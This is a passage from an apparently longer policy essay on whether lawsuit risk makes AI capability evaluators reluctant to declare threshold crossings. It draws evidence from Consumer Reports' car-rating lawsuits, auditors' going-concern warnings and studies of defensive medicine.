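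The parties settled on July 8, 2004. Suzuki neither demanded nor received money, according to the joint statement in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004). Consumers Union stood by its tests and retracted nothing, but it agreed that readers may have misunderstood its 1996 statement that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", which referred only to the severe turns in its test, not to routine driving. Both sides promised to keep the tests and the lawsuit out of their advertising and fundraising. They could still cite their earlier publications on the Samurai if they also supplied the joint statement.

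A Suzuki vice president called the clarification "a huge issue for us". Richard Samp, a lawyer who had supported Suzuki in court, said that libel plaintiffs often care more about a public statement that restores their reputation than about money, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004). Suzuki had another reason to attack the review, because it was defending suits by people hurt in Samurai rollovers and its lawyer blamed the review for an increase in them. An AI developer facing suits from victims would have a similar reason to discredit an evaluator's warning. A company's chance of winning damages therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will sue.

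No court decided whether the Samurai was unusually dangerous. Consumers Union pointed to more than 200 deaths in Samurai rollovers, while the joint statement said that government studies had found the vehicle's real-world record to be within the range of other utility vehicles. We therefore don't know whether the rating was a false alarm, but the legal costs would have been about the same if it was.

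### Isuzu and the near miss

Isuzu sued in July 1997 over the magazine's finding that the 1995 and 1996 Trooper was prone to roll over. It also sued Pittle personally (The Auto Channel, *Isuzu Files Lawsuit Against Consumers Union*, 1997). A personal suit can frighten an evaluator's staff even if the organisation can afford to fight it.

Isuzu asked for $242m at a two-month jury trial in 2000. The jury found 8 of the 17 disputed statements false and one of those eight reckless, but awarded no damages, according to CBS News' *Jury Clears Consumer Reports*. The foreman said eight of the ten jurors had wanted to give Isuzu as much as $25m, but did not because they could not find clear and convincing evidence that Consumers Union had set out to disparage the Trooper.

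The high standard of proof probably saved Consumers Union a great deal of money. But the outcome was close, and a lawyer could not honestly have told a small evaluator that it faced no risk of such a verdict.

### What it costs to win

Consumers Union's lawyer, Michael Pollet, told Tannenbaum that the organization had spent between $5m and $6m on the Suzuki case by the summer of 2003, before the trial had begun. That is roughly $10m in 2026 money. METR could survive a bill of that size, but an evaluator funded by a $1m grant could not.

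In the cut-off model, even a suit that the evaluator would win adds to k, the extra cost of declaring. Suppose any declaration has a 1% chance of provoking a suit that the evaluator is certain to win but that costs it $10m. Then k is $0.1m. If a missed crossing also costs the evaluator $0.1m, as in the earlier example, and it expects to pay no damages for a false alarm, its cut-off is 0.1/0.1, or 1, so it never declares.

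A 1% chance may be too low for the harshest verdicts. Between 1988 and mid-2003, Consumers Union put 136 vehicles through the short course and rated three "Not Acceptable", according to a statement carried in The Auto Channel's *Jim Guest President, Consumer Reports Comments on 9th Circuit Opinion in Suzuki* (2003). The makers of two of those three sued. Three is a tiny sample, and one of the makers waited eight years to sue, but the record suggests that the verdicts that matter most are the most likely to draw suits.

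The suit by the retailer Sharper Image was much cheaper to defend. The company sued in September 2003, after *Consumer Reports* called its Ionic Breeze air cleaner "ineffective". In November 2004 a federal judge in California dismissed the case under the state's anti-SLAPP law, and Sharper Image had to pay $525,000 towards Consumers Union's legal fees.

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", works by exhausting a critic whether or not the suit succeeds. California's 1992 law against such suits lets the critic ask for dismissal near the start. The critic must first show that the suit arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then produce enough evidence to show that it could win. In state court, the request normally freezes the exchange of documents and testimony, which is usually the most expensive stage before a trial. If the critic succeeds, the company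 pays the critic's legal fees.

If early dismissal cuts the evaluator's net cost from $10m to $1m, k falls to $10,000 and the cut-off to 0.10, the same as the public's cut-off in the example. If the evaluator recovers most of its fees, its net cost might be lower still. The fee rule also discourages weak suits, although a few hundred thousand dollars would matter little to a leading AI developer.

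The protection from anti-SLAPP laws depends heavily on where the developer sues. Some states have weak laws or none, and several federal appeals courts refuse to apply the state laws. Even federal courts in California apply only part of the state's law, and often allow the exchange of evidence to go ahead. The laws also do less against a claim for breach of confidentiality, because a developer can easily show that it might win if the evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement and then published the secret.

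### Whether the tester became more timid

Pollet said that the rising costs had not changed how Consumers Union reviewed products. Consumers Union's conduct is better evidence than that statement, which a defendant's lawyer would make in any case. It kept using the short course that Suzuki was attacking, and it rated the 2001 Mitsubishi Montero Limited "Not Acceptable" on that course while Suzuki's suit was still pending. Pittle, whom Isuzu had sued by name, testified to the US Senate about the safety risks of sport-utility vehicles (Pittle 2003).

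This counts against the premise that evaluators change their findings in response to the suits they expect, at least for a large tester with a strong sense of mission. But Consumers Union was unusual because it estimated that more than 16 million people read its car assessments, and its income came largely from readers, who presumably valued blunt warnings. The incentive to keep those readers could offset the fear of suits. METR's donors may give it a similar incentive, but an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has none.

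Smaller testers might have reacted differently, and there would be no record of the reviews they decided not to publish. After the settlement, the First Amendment scholar Ronald Collins told the *Los Angeles Times* that the media "still must think twice" about such stories because of the time and cost of litigation. His claim is an informed guess, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Car makers usually kept quiet after a bad review because they hoped for a "Best Buy" rating later, according to The Irish Times' *Suzuki aims to give US press a Goliath-sized headache*. An AI developer may likewise want a favourable report from METR one day, but it can also hire a friendlier evaluator.

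Consumers Union had another advantage that AI evaluators usually lack. It bought its cars and signed no contract with their makers, so Suzuki could not accuse it of breaking an agreement or stop it from testing the next model. During the dispute, Consumers Union kept testing Suzukis and recommended one, the Vitara. An AI evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer for access.

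## Auditors' warnings that a company may fail

An auditor has less freedom than *Consumer Reports* because the company it examines has agreed to the audit, pays for it and supplies most of the evidence, much as an AI evaluator depends on a developer. American law requires the auditor of a listed company to assess whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for the next year. An auditor that has such doubt must say so in its published report, even though the client may hate the warning, which accountants call a going-concern opinion.

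Auditors can make the same two errors as AI evaluators. They can warn about a company that survives, which is a false alarm, or give a clean report to one that then fails, the equivalent of a missed crossing. They must also choose a cut-off probability of failure above which they warn. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a study of American auditors, notes that auditing rules don't define "substantial doubt", so auditors have considerable discretion over where to set the cut-off.

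Most of an auditor's legal risk comes from failing to warn that a company may collapse. Shareholders who lose money in an unexpected collapse can bring a class action against the auditor, which may be the only defendant with money left. A client that resents a warning usually hires another auditor instead of suing. Investors' lawsuits can ruin an audit firm. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest in America, went bankrupt in 1990 because of costly lawsuits, and the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue.

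Auditing therefore tests only whether professionals change their findings in response to the lawsuits they expect. It is a good test because American courts and lawmakers have changed auditors' liability several times, and researchers can count the public warnings before and after each change.

### How often the warnings are wrong

In 2013, Carson and co-authors reviewed the research on going-concern opinions. In the American studies, roughly 80% to 90% of the companies that auditors warned about did not go bankrupt in the following year. Roughly 40% to 50% of the companies that did go bankrupt had received no warning.

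Newer American data show a similar rate of needless warnings. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* covers 2,921 first-time warnings from 1999 to 2015, and 16.8% of those companies entered bankruptcy within a year. Researchers often study only first-time warnings because a company with a repeat warning has already survived one. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, which draws on more than 6,700 annual reports for the 2025 financial year, shows that 19.6% had a warning and that more than 70% of those warnings repeated one from the year before.

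These figures allow a rough estimate of the auditors' cut-off. If auditors warn only when the probability of failure exceeds their cut-off, the cut-off must be lower than the average probability among the companies they warn about. For first-time warnings, that average was about 17% if auditors' estimates were about right overall, so the cut-off was below about 17%. In the model's formula, a cut-off of 17% means that a missed failure is about five times as bad for the auditor as a needless warning.

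The true ratio may be lower, because some companies avoid bankruptcy only by selling themselves in distress or closing quietly, and few people would call a warning about those companies needless. Still, auditors seem much more willing to warn than the evaluator in the earlier example, which waited until a crossing was 95% likely.

Despite this low cut-off, auditors miss many failures. The American Bankruptcy Institute published an analysis of 188 American companies that filed annual accounts and then went bankrupt, mostly around the time of the financial crisis. The "Big Four" audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had given no warning for 43% of their bankrupt clients, and smaller firms had given none for 20% of theirs. Only two of the ten largest bankruptcies of the crisis had followed a going-concern opinion, according to a member of the American audit regulator cited in Cooley's *PCAOB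 Issues Concept Release Rethinking Auditors' Reports*.

Large companies can fail suddenly, for example when lenders lose confidence within a few weeks, so a careful auditor may have seen little cause for doubt months earlier. A high rate of missed failures therefore doesn't show that auditors were afraid to warn. AI evaluators could likewise miss many threshold crossings because their tests are weak. To find out whether liability matters, researchers have to see whether warnings change when liability does.

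British auditors warn less often. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and Ji, 2024) studied the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and found that about three in four had received no warning from their auditors in the year before they collapsed. Among the Big Four, the share of collapsed clients that had received a warning ranged from 20% at EY to 38% at KPMG. At other firms it was 17%.

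British auditors also have less to fear from investors, because a 1990 House of Lords decision, *Caparo v. Dickman*, made it very hard for shareholders to sue them for negligence. Regulators have not compensated for this with large fines. Brackley and colleagues calculate that fines for poor audits came to 0.85% of the Big Four's profits between 2015 and 2022. Low liability and few warnings fit the model's prediction, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the British and American researchers chose their companies differently and the two countries have different insolvency laws.

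The British accountants' professional body, ICAEW, objected that the research ignored company directors' role in failures and said too little about the government's decision to halt reform. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reports that in January the government gave up on reform altogether because it thought the changes, promised since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, would cost companies too much.

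### The 1995 reform

In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it much harder for investors to win class actions against auditors. It raised the standard a complaint must meet to survive early dismissal. Investors had also been able to collect all of their damages from any one defendant, but under the Act an auditor that had not knowingly broken the law generally paid only for its own share of the responsibility.

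That second change matters most when a client has failed, because the client can no longer pay. Suppose investors lose $100m and a jury puts 10% of the blame on the auditor. Under the old rule the auditor might have to pay the full $100m, and under the new one about $10m. If the auditor's chance of losing such a suit also fell from 10% to 5%, its expected cost for a missed failure (c_m) would drop from $10m to $0.5m. If a needless warning costs it $1m, its cut-off would rise from 0.09 to 0.67. These numbers are invented and the real change was surely smaller, but the model still predicts fewer warnings after 1995.

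Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, studied 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998 and checked whether each company's last audit report before the bankruptcy contained a going-concern warning. After adjusting for company size, financial stress, debt default, how long the auditor took to report and how soon the bankruptcy followed, they found that auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that failed after the Reform Act than about those that failed before it.

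Geiger (2001) adds in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, a summary for practising accountants, that warnings were less common among the bankrupt companies with low financial stress, where auditors had more leeway. Auditors have little choice but to warn when a company cannot pay its debts, so liability probably has most of its effect in doubtful cases. Such cases are likely to be common in AI evaluation because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

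*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) confirmed the result in a larger sample of 694 stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Warnings again became significantly less likely after the Act, and the fall was especially large at the Big 6, then the six largest accounting firms. The Big 6 had attracted many of the class actions because they could pay large settlements, so they had the most to gain from the reform.

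Both studies looked only at companies that failed, so they can show that auditors missed more failures, but not whether auditors also gave fewer needless warnings. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 1,871 companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. It found that auditors were less likely to warn such companies in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely still in 1999–2000.

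The three studies measured how auditors responded, not what the public gained or lost, so they don't show that the reform did harm overall. If the threat of lawsuits had been pushing auditors to warn too often before 1995, fewer warnings might have been an improvement.

### Other explanations for the fall in warnings

The growth of the American economy from 1991 until early 2001 is an obvious rival explanation. The researchers adjusted for each company's finances, but auditors may have shared the general optimism of the late 1990s and expected weak companies to recover. Comparing earlier with later years can't easily separate the effect of that optimism from the effect of a reduced fear of lawsuits.

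The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the supervision of auditors after Enron collapsed, is less of a problem because all three samples end by 2001. Enron failed in December 2001, and the shock would have made auditors more willing to warn. Changes in audit standards don't explain the fall either. The profession had adopted its going-concern standard in the late 1980s, and the 1995 Act wrote the requirement into federal law, which should have encouraged warnings.

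Other legal changes also reduced auditors' liability around the time of the Act. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* that investors could not sue people who merely helped someone else commit securities fraud, which protected auditors too. The fall in warnings may therefore reflect several reductions in liability, but that would still support the premise that auditors respond to the lawsuits they expect.

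The best answer to the problem of the economic cycle comes from legal changes that affected only some states. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) uses two of them. California's highest court sharply restricted outsiders' negligence suits against auditors in 1992, and New Jersey's legislature did the same in 1995. The paper compares how warnings to distressed companies changed in each state after its reform with how they changed among similar companies elsewhere, which a national boom would also have affected.

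After the reforms in California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995, auditors became significantly less likely to warn companies in those states, relative to companies in other states. Nationwide, they also warned distressed companies more often in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily. Another event specific to California might explain the change there, but a similar coincidence would have had to occur in New Jersey three years later. This is the strongest evidence in auditing that auditors' findings vary with their liability.

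The Supreme Court's *Stoneridge* decision of 2008 offers a partial test of whether auditors' reputations make liability unnecessary, as some gatekeeper theorists would expect. The decision again narrowed investors' right to sue firms that had played a secondary part in a fraud, while auditors' reputations stayed the same. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* describes a study which found that investors responded by marking down the shares of companies with Big Four auditors. The results were strongest for audit firms with risky clients, including clients that had received going-concern opinions. Investors thus did not regard reputation as a full substitute for liability. However, they may have valued the right to sue mostly as insurance against losses, so the share prices don't show whether they expected worse audits.

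### Whether a warning protects the auditor

If auditors warn because they fear being sued, they presumably believe that a warning will protect them. Whether it does is hard to check, because auditors are more likely to warn about clients they expect to end up in court. A simple comparison could therefore find more suits after warnings even if each warning made a suit less likely.

Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, estimated two equations together to separate the effect of expected lawsuit risk on auditors' warnings from the effect of warnings on lawsuits. One equation explained the decision to warn, and the other explained whether investors sued the auditor. The method can separate the two effects only if some of the factors in one equation have no direct influence on the other outcome, which Kaplan and Williams could not prove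 from the data.

W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013) describes a study that began with 1,211 listed companies involved in securities class actions between 1986 and 2009. The researchers narrowed these to 147 financially stressed companies with major auditors, and found the outcomes of 127 lawsuits. Stressed companies had to have two consecutive years of losses and accumulated losses on their balance sheets. Auditors had issued a warning in about a third of the lawsuits over troubled companies.

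Kaplan and Williams found that auditors warned more often when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and that investors were less likely to sue auditors who had warned. Auditors who had warned and were sued anyway were less likely to pay a large settlement (more than $2m). The results for dismissals and small settlements were less clear. Kaplan thought some of these cases might have been nuisance suits, which an audit firm may settle for a small sum whether or not it issued a warning. The sample is small, but the results held throughout a period that included the 1995 and 2002 reforms.

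A warning probably protects auditors because investors who ignored it can't easily claim they weren't told. Declaring a crossing might protect an AI evaluator in the same way. If the developer released the model anyway and someone got hurt, the victims would blame the developer. But this protection is worth little to the evaluator if victims rarely sue. In the earlier example, a declaration can save the evaluator at most $0.1m.

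Auditors can also get some protection from liability without giving a full warning. American audit reports now often include "critical audit matters", passages about the judgements the auditor found especially difficult. *How Management Disclosure and Auditor Disclosure Affect Auditor Liability* (Owens, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) finds that including such a passage reduces the auditor's liability. An auditor with doubts about a company's survival might therefore be tempted to describe a difficult judgement without issuing the formal opinion. AI evaluators can similarly describe a difficult judgement without declaring that a capability threshold has been crossed.

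### More warnings or better ones

Auditors who fear being sued over missed failures can lower their cut-off for issuing a warning, which produces more needless warnings, or investigate more thoroughly, which could reduce both missed failures and needless warnings. The difference matters because anyone who wants AI evaluators to be more afraid of missing a crossing presumably wants better evaluations, not just more declarations.

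*Federal Judge Ideology* finds more needless warnings. It starts from the same formula as the one for evaluators, but splits the cost of a missed failure into the probability of a suit and the wealth the auditor stands to lose. Suppose a needless warning costs the auditor $1m and a successful suit costs it $100m. If investors never sue, the cut-off is 1. Raising the chance of a suit to 5% lowers the cut-off to 0.17, but raising it to 10% lowers the cut-off only to 0.09. Because the first increase has by far the largest effect, a firm that investors rarely sue should respond more strongly to added risk than one that already expects suits.

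The study measures the risk in each region by the chance that a random panel of three federal appeals judges would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents. Earlier research had found that companies in regions with more liberal judges faced more investor suits, fewer dismissals and larger settlements.

In regions where auditors were more likely to be sued, audit firms outside the Big Four warned distressed companies more often, but also gave more needless warnings. The Big Four's behaviour did not change with the risk of lawsuits. Where that risk was low, the smaller firms warned less often than the Big Four, which the study attributes to the smaller firms' wish to keep clients.

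The results on firm size are mixed. The 1995 reform had its largest effect on the biggest firms, the judges' politics affected only the smaller ones, and Anantharaman and colleagues found no significant difference between big and small firms. The reform may have removed a risk that fell mainly on the big firms, whereas liberal judges added to a risk that small firms had barely felt before. If so, AI evaluators, who have so far faced no suits from victims, may respond strongly to even a modest chance of one.

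Auditors can also become too cautious after a large audit failure. *Once Bitten Once Shy* (2016) compares audit firms implicated in such a failure with firms that were not involved. Afterward, the implicated firms became more likely to warn about clients that did not later fail, and their reports became less accurate overall. They had apparently become more afraid of missing a failing client but no better at identifying one. Damage to their reputations may have frightened them as much as lawsuits did.

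Australian evidence suggests the opposite. Auditors there issued more going-concern warnings after several large companies collapsed in 2001. *Auditors' going-concern-modified opinions after 2001* (Carey, Kortum and Moroney, 2012) compared companies that received their first warning before and after the collapses, and found that about the same share survived. If auditors had only lowered their cut-off for issuing a warning, the additional warnings should have gone to healthier companies and a larger share should have survived. Either the auditors had become better at judging companies or more companies were in serious trouble.

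A reform can plausibly improve auditors' judgement when it requires more work as well as threatening a penalty. Foster and Ward point out in *Are Auditors' Going-Concern Evaluations More Useful After SOX?* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required more extensive audit procedures, which should have made auditors' reports more meaningful. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be a duty to run certain tests, with enough time and access to do them properly. An evaluator that faced lawsuits for missing crossings but could not get more access would have little choice but to declare crossings more often.

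Making the client liable may also help. Fox School of Business (2025) summarises a study of a state rule that limits auditors' ability to blame a negligent client when outsiders sue. Between 2000 and 2015, companies in states that rejected the rule, where clients bore more of the legal risk, had to correct their published accounts less often, apparently because they took more care. Corrected accounts are not the same as missed warnings, but the study suggests that holding AI developers liable could reduce errors even if evaluators' own liability stayed low.

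### When the client objects

Auditors can lose clients by issuing unwelcome reports. Chow and Rice found in 1982 that American companies were more likely to change auditor after an unfavourable opinion, although those that changed did not seem more likely to get a clean report the next year than those that stayed. Clive Lennox later argued that this was the wrong comparison, because companies that change auditor may be in worse shape. He instead estimated what report each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Researchers who applied his approach to distressed American companies between 2004 and 2015 found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions after a warning, more often by moving to an audit firm outside the Big Four.

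Auditors face commercial pressure to stay quiet, and liability seems to offset some of it. *Insider trading, litigation concerns, and auditor going-concern opinions* (2013) examines companies whose managers were selling their own shares. These managers have a strong reason to want a clean report, since a warning could cut the share price before they finish selling. Auditors were less likely to warn about companies with more insider selling, especially when the client was important to the auditor's income. The pattern was weaker where auditors had reason to worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and it declined significantly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

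Auditors may not notice that they are giving in to pressure. In one experiment, auditors who feared losing a client read the evidence as a sign that the company would survive, and tended to recommend a clean report. Those who faced a high risk of a lawsuit read it as a sign that the company would fail, and tended to recommend a warning. These different readings fully accounted for the different recommendations, so the auditors were probably not knowingly choosing the safer report. An honest AI evaluator could be affected in the same way, and asking its staff whether they felt pressure would not reveal it.

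*Federal Judge Ideology* also lists a client lawsuit as a possible consequence of a needless warning. But the client would be in a weak position. It would have to show that a competent auditor would have had no substantial doubt, and its survival would prove little, because a company with a 20% chance of failing usually survives. It would also have to disclose its financial records while trying to reassure lenders, and a company in financial trouble has little money for lawyers. A leading AI developer would have the same difficulty proving that the warning was wrong, but it could easily afford to sue.

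AI evaluators also stand to lose more than auditors do when their warnings are correct. An auditor that correctly warns about a failing company loses little extra if the client fires it, since it would probably have lost the client in the bankruptcy anyway, so k, the extra cost of declaring, is small. A developer whose AI model has crossed a threshold stays in business, perhaps with more customers because of the model's abilities, and still decides which evaluators may examine its next model.

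## Defensive medicine

In American military hospitals, some patients can sue and others in the same hospital cannot, so comparing how doctors treat the two groups comes close to measuring the whole effect of the fear of lawsuits. The studies of auditors could not do this, because none of the legal changes they used removed liability altogether. Doctors also make millions of recorded decisions a year, which lets researchers detect fairly small changes in behaviour.

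Defensive medicine takes two forms. In assurance, a doctor orders tests, referrals or treatment of little use to the patient, so that nobody can later say the doctor missed something. In avoidance, a doctor turns away risky patients or stops performing risky procedures. An AI evaluator would be practising avoidance if it declined to assess a dangerous model, or assessed it and wrote an inconclusive report to stay out of trouble.

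Malpractice law punishes a missed diagnosis far more than an unneeded test. A patient who sues has to prove both negligence and an injury that a court can compensate. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed has a serious injury, and the scan the doctor didn't order looks like an obvious precaution in hindsight. An unneeded scan usually injures nobody, a health insurer pays most of the cost, and the patient may be glad of the reassurance.

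If a scan costs $500 and missing a tumour does $250,000 of harm, the scan is worth its cost when the chance of a tumour is above 0.2%. A doctor who pays nothing for the scan but could be sued for missing the tumour has a reason to order it whenever that chance is above zero.

### What doctors report

The best-known survey is by David Studdert and colleagues, who questioned 824 Pennsylvania doctors by post in 2003. The doctors worked in six specialties with a high risk of suits, which Chan lists in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* as emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedics, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. About 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals, according to Fox News' *Doctors Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*. About four in ten had also restricted their practice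 in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients with complicated problems.

Surveys elsewhere have had similar results. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a 2012 survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans solely to protect themselves. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, more than four-fifths said that worries about malpractice influenced their use of imaging.

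Studies of what doctors did when malpractice law changed have found much smaller effects on medical spending than one would expect from such figures.

### Heart patients and damage caps

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients with serious heart disease covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Many states limited malpractice suits in the second half of the 1980s. Where a reform directly reduced doctors' liability, such as by capping damages, spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

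The extra treatment had a slight benefit. NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* estimates that it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. Spending fell more among patients with the milder form of heart disease, whose need for intensive treatment was less clear. Auditors likewise responded most in doubtful cases after the 1995 reform.

The result has not held up very well. The Congressional Budget Office later found a 5.2% fall in Medicare's hospital spending after damage caps. Once it adjusted for hospital prices before Medicare changed its payment system in 1984, the fall shrank to 1.6% and could easily have been due to chance.

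*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) examined a newer wave of reforms, in which nine states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2002 and 2005. The study compared them with 20 states that had no cap, using the records of about 2 million Medicare patients a year. If doctors had been ordering tests out of fear of lawsuits, testing should have fallen in the nine states, but it rose. Heart stress tests increased by roughly 4% to 6% relative to the other states, and CT and MRI scans probably increased as well. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and may have fallen by a similar percentage. The study found no effect on death rates.

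A companion study suggests a reason. After the caps, doctors who suspected heart disease were less likely to begin with catheterisation, which involves threading a tube into the heart and gives a fairly definite answer. They used more stress tests instead, which are safer but less precise, and were much less likely to follow a stress test with catheterisation. Doctors who worried less about suits may have been more willing to accept some uncertainty about the diagnosis. One kind of defensive medicine declined, even though the number of tests went up.

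In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 findings on tort reform. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce treatment outside diagnosis and childbirth without making patients worse off, which implies that some of the treatment had been defensive. They found no clear effect on diagnostic testing, although doctors name testing as their main defensive practice. For example, a recent study found no effect on testing from the caps that North Carolina and Tennessee introduced in 2011.

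### Patients who cannot sue

A cap leaves most of a doctor's liability in place, so studies of caps can't show how doctors would behave with no liability. Military medicine comes closer to that situation, because active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their spouses and children can sue, as can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) notes that service members can now claim compensation from the Department of Defense but still cannot sue.

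In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber used hospital records from 2003 to 2013. Because base hospitals differ from civilian ones in many ways besides liability, Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between base and civilian care for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same gap for family members and retirees, who could sue in either place. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could.

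NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that both methods gave about the same answer. When patients could not sue, spending was about 5% lower and doctors did 22% less diagnostic testing. There was no sign that patients fared worse, though the study could not rule it out.

This is the best evidence on how strongly doctors respond to liability, but it may understate the effect. Doctors on a base treat both service members and their families, and probably don't practice differently with each group. Many also trained alongside civilian doctors. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than doctors elsewhere, so they gain less from ordering an unnecessary test, and their active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

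### Why surveys give bigger numbers

The 93% in the Pennsylvania survey is a share of doctors, while the 5% in the military study is a share of spending, so the two figures hardly conflict. If 93 out of 100 doctors each devoted 5% of their spending to defensive care, that care would make up just under 5% of all spending.

When researchers ask doctors about particular decisions, the resulting estimates are much closer to those from natural experiments. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review* cites an estimate that purely defensive orders account for 2.9% of the cost of hospital care, and partly defensive ones for another 10.1%. The larger second figure shows that doctors often have mixed motives. A doctor who orders a scan may fear a lawsuit, but may also want to be thorough or have a patient who insists on it. The doctor can truthfully call this scan defensive in a survey, but it counts as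 defensive in a natural experiment only if the doctor would have skipped it under a different law.

The Pennsylvania survey also took place just after several insurers had left the state and the rest had raised their premiums sharply, and Studdert chose Pennsylvania because it was so hard hit, according to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*. Doctors who were asking politicians for protection from lawsuits had some reason to emphasise the damage that lawsuits did.

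Natural experiments have the opposite weakness and can miss defensive habits that no longer depend on the law. The neurosurgeons' survey describes how scans for back pain that surgeons ordered to protect themselves are becoming a normal part of the first examination. Once that happens, omitting the scan falls below the usual standard of care, and doctors may order it without thinking about lawyers. *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department*, a 2024 study of a blood test for heart damage, makes a similar point about routine tests, although half of the doctors in that study still said they would order fewer without legal threats. A change in the law would take years to undo such habits, if it undid them at all.

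The true effect of liability is probably somewhat above 5% of spending and well below what the surveys seem to imply.

### Fear and actual exposure

American doctors have good reason to expect to be sued at some point. Jena, Seabury and colleagues examined the records of 40,916 doctors insured by one large company between 1991 and 2005. In an average year, 7.4% of them faced a claim, but only 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. Over a career, nearly every doctor in a high-risk specialty could expect at least one claim.

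Malpractice claims pose little financial danger to doctors. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point out that claims rarely exceed a doctor's insurance cover, and that insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a doctor who is sued pays no more than a colleague who isn't. Insurance does not cover the lost time, the distress or the damage to a doctor's reputation. Any payment on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search. Claims are settled an average of six years after the injury, so a doctor can spend years facing an accusation.

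Doctors also overestimate the risk. In a 1992 study by Lawthers and colleagues, New York doctors estimated their chance of being sued at about three times the true figure. Their fears seem to influence their decisions more than the law does. Emily Carrier and colleagues matched doctors' answers about malpractice with their Medicare records and found that the most worried doctors tested patients with chest pain, headaches or back pain more aggressively. Schneider, in *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*, reports that their state's cap on damages made no such difference. Worried doctors may be more cautious in general, so this doesn't prove that fear caused the extra tests.

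Actual suits matter too, probably because they are hard to ignore. Hospitals admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in places and years with more malpractice claims, according to *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*. Carroll, Cutler and Jena found that emergency doctors in Florida saw fewer patients and spent more on each after a patient accused them of malpractice, even when the accusation was unsuccessful.

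For AI evaluators, this means that the cut-off formula should use the chances of a suit as the evaluator perceives them. Overestimating the chances of both kinds of suit threefold would leave the cut-off unchanged. But an evaluator may well overestimate them unequally, because it deals with the developer's staff every week and has probably negotiated with its lawyers, whereas the victims of a future attack are hypothetical. Suppose an evaluator really has a 1% chance of losing $10m over either error, which gives a cut-off of 0.5. If it believes that the developer has a 10% chance of suing and winning, its cut-off rises to 0.91. It is therefore only partly reassuring that no developer has sued so far, since evaluators may still expect a suit.

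### How few injured patients sue

A doctor's fear looks even more excessive given how rarely mistakes lead to a claim. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed about 30,000 patient records from 1984 at New York hospitals to identify injuries caused by negligence. The researchers then searched for malpractice claims by the same patients and reported in 1991 that fewer than 2% of the negligent injuries had led to one. A later study of hospitals in Utah and Colorado found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

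These figures support the premise that the victims of a missed crossing rarely sue the evaluator. Injured patients know who treated them, have a right to see their records and can often find a lawyer who charges nothing unless the case succeeds, yet almost none of them sue. Some never learn that a mistake caused their injury, and lawyers turn down many others because the likely damages wouldn't cover the cost of the case. Somebody harmed in an AI-assisted cyberattack would be in an even weaker position. A large disaster would be different, because the damages would be big enough to attract lawyers.

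But even this small number of claims changes how doctors behave. One reason may be that many claims don't result from negligence. In both hospital studies, reviewers judged that most of the patients who sued had not suffered a negligent injury. A doctor can't avoid suits by being careful, and may conclude that only more tests will help.

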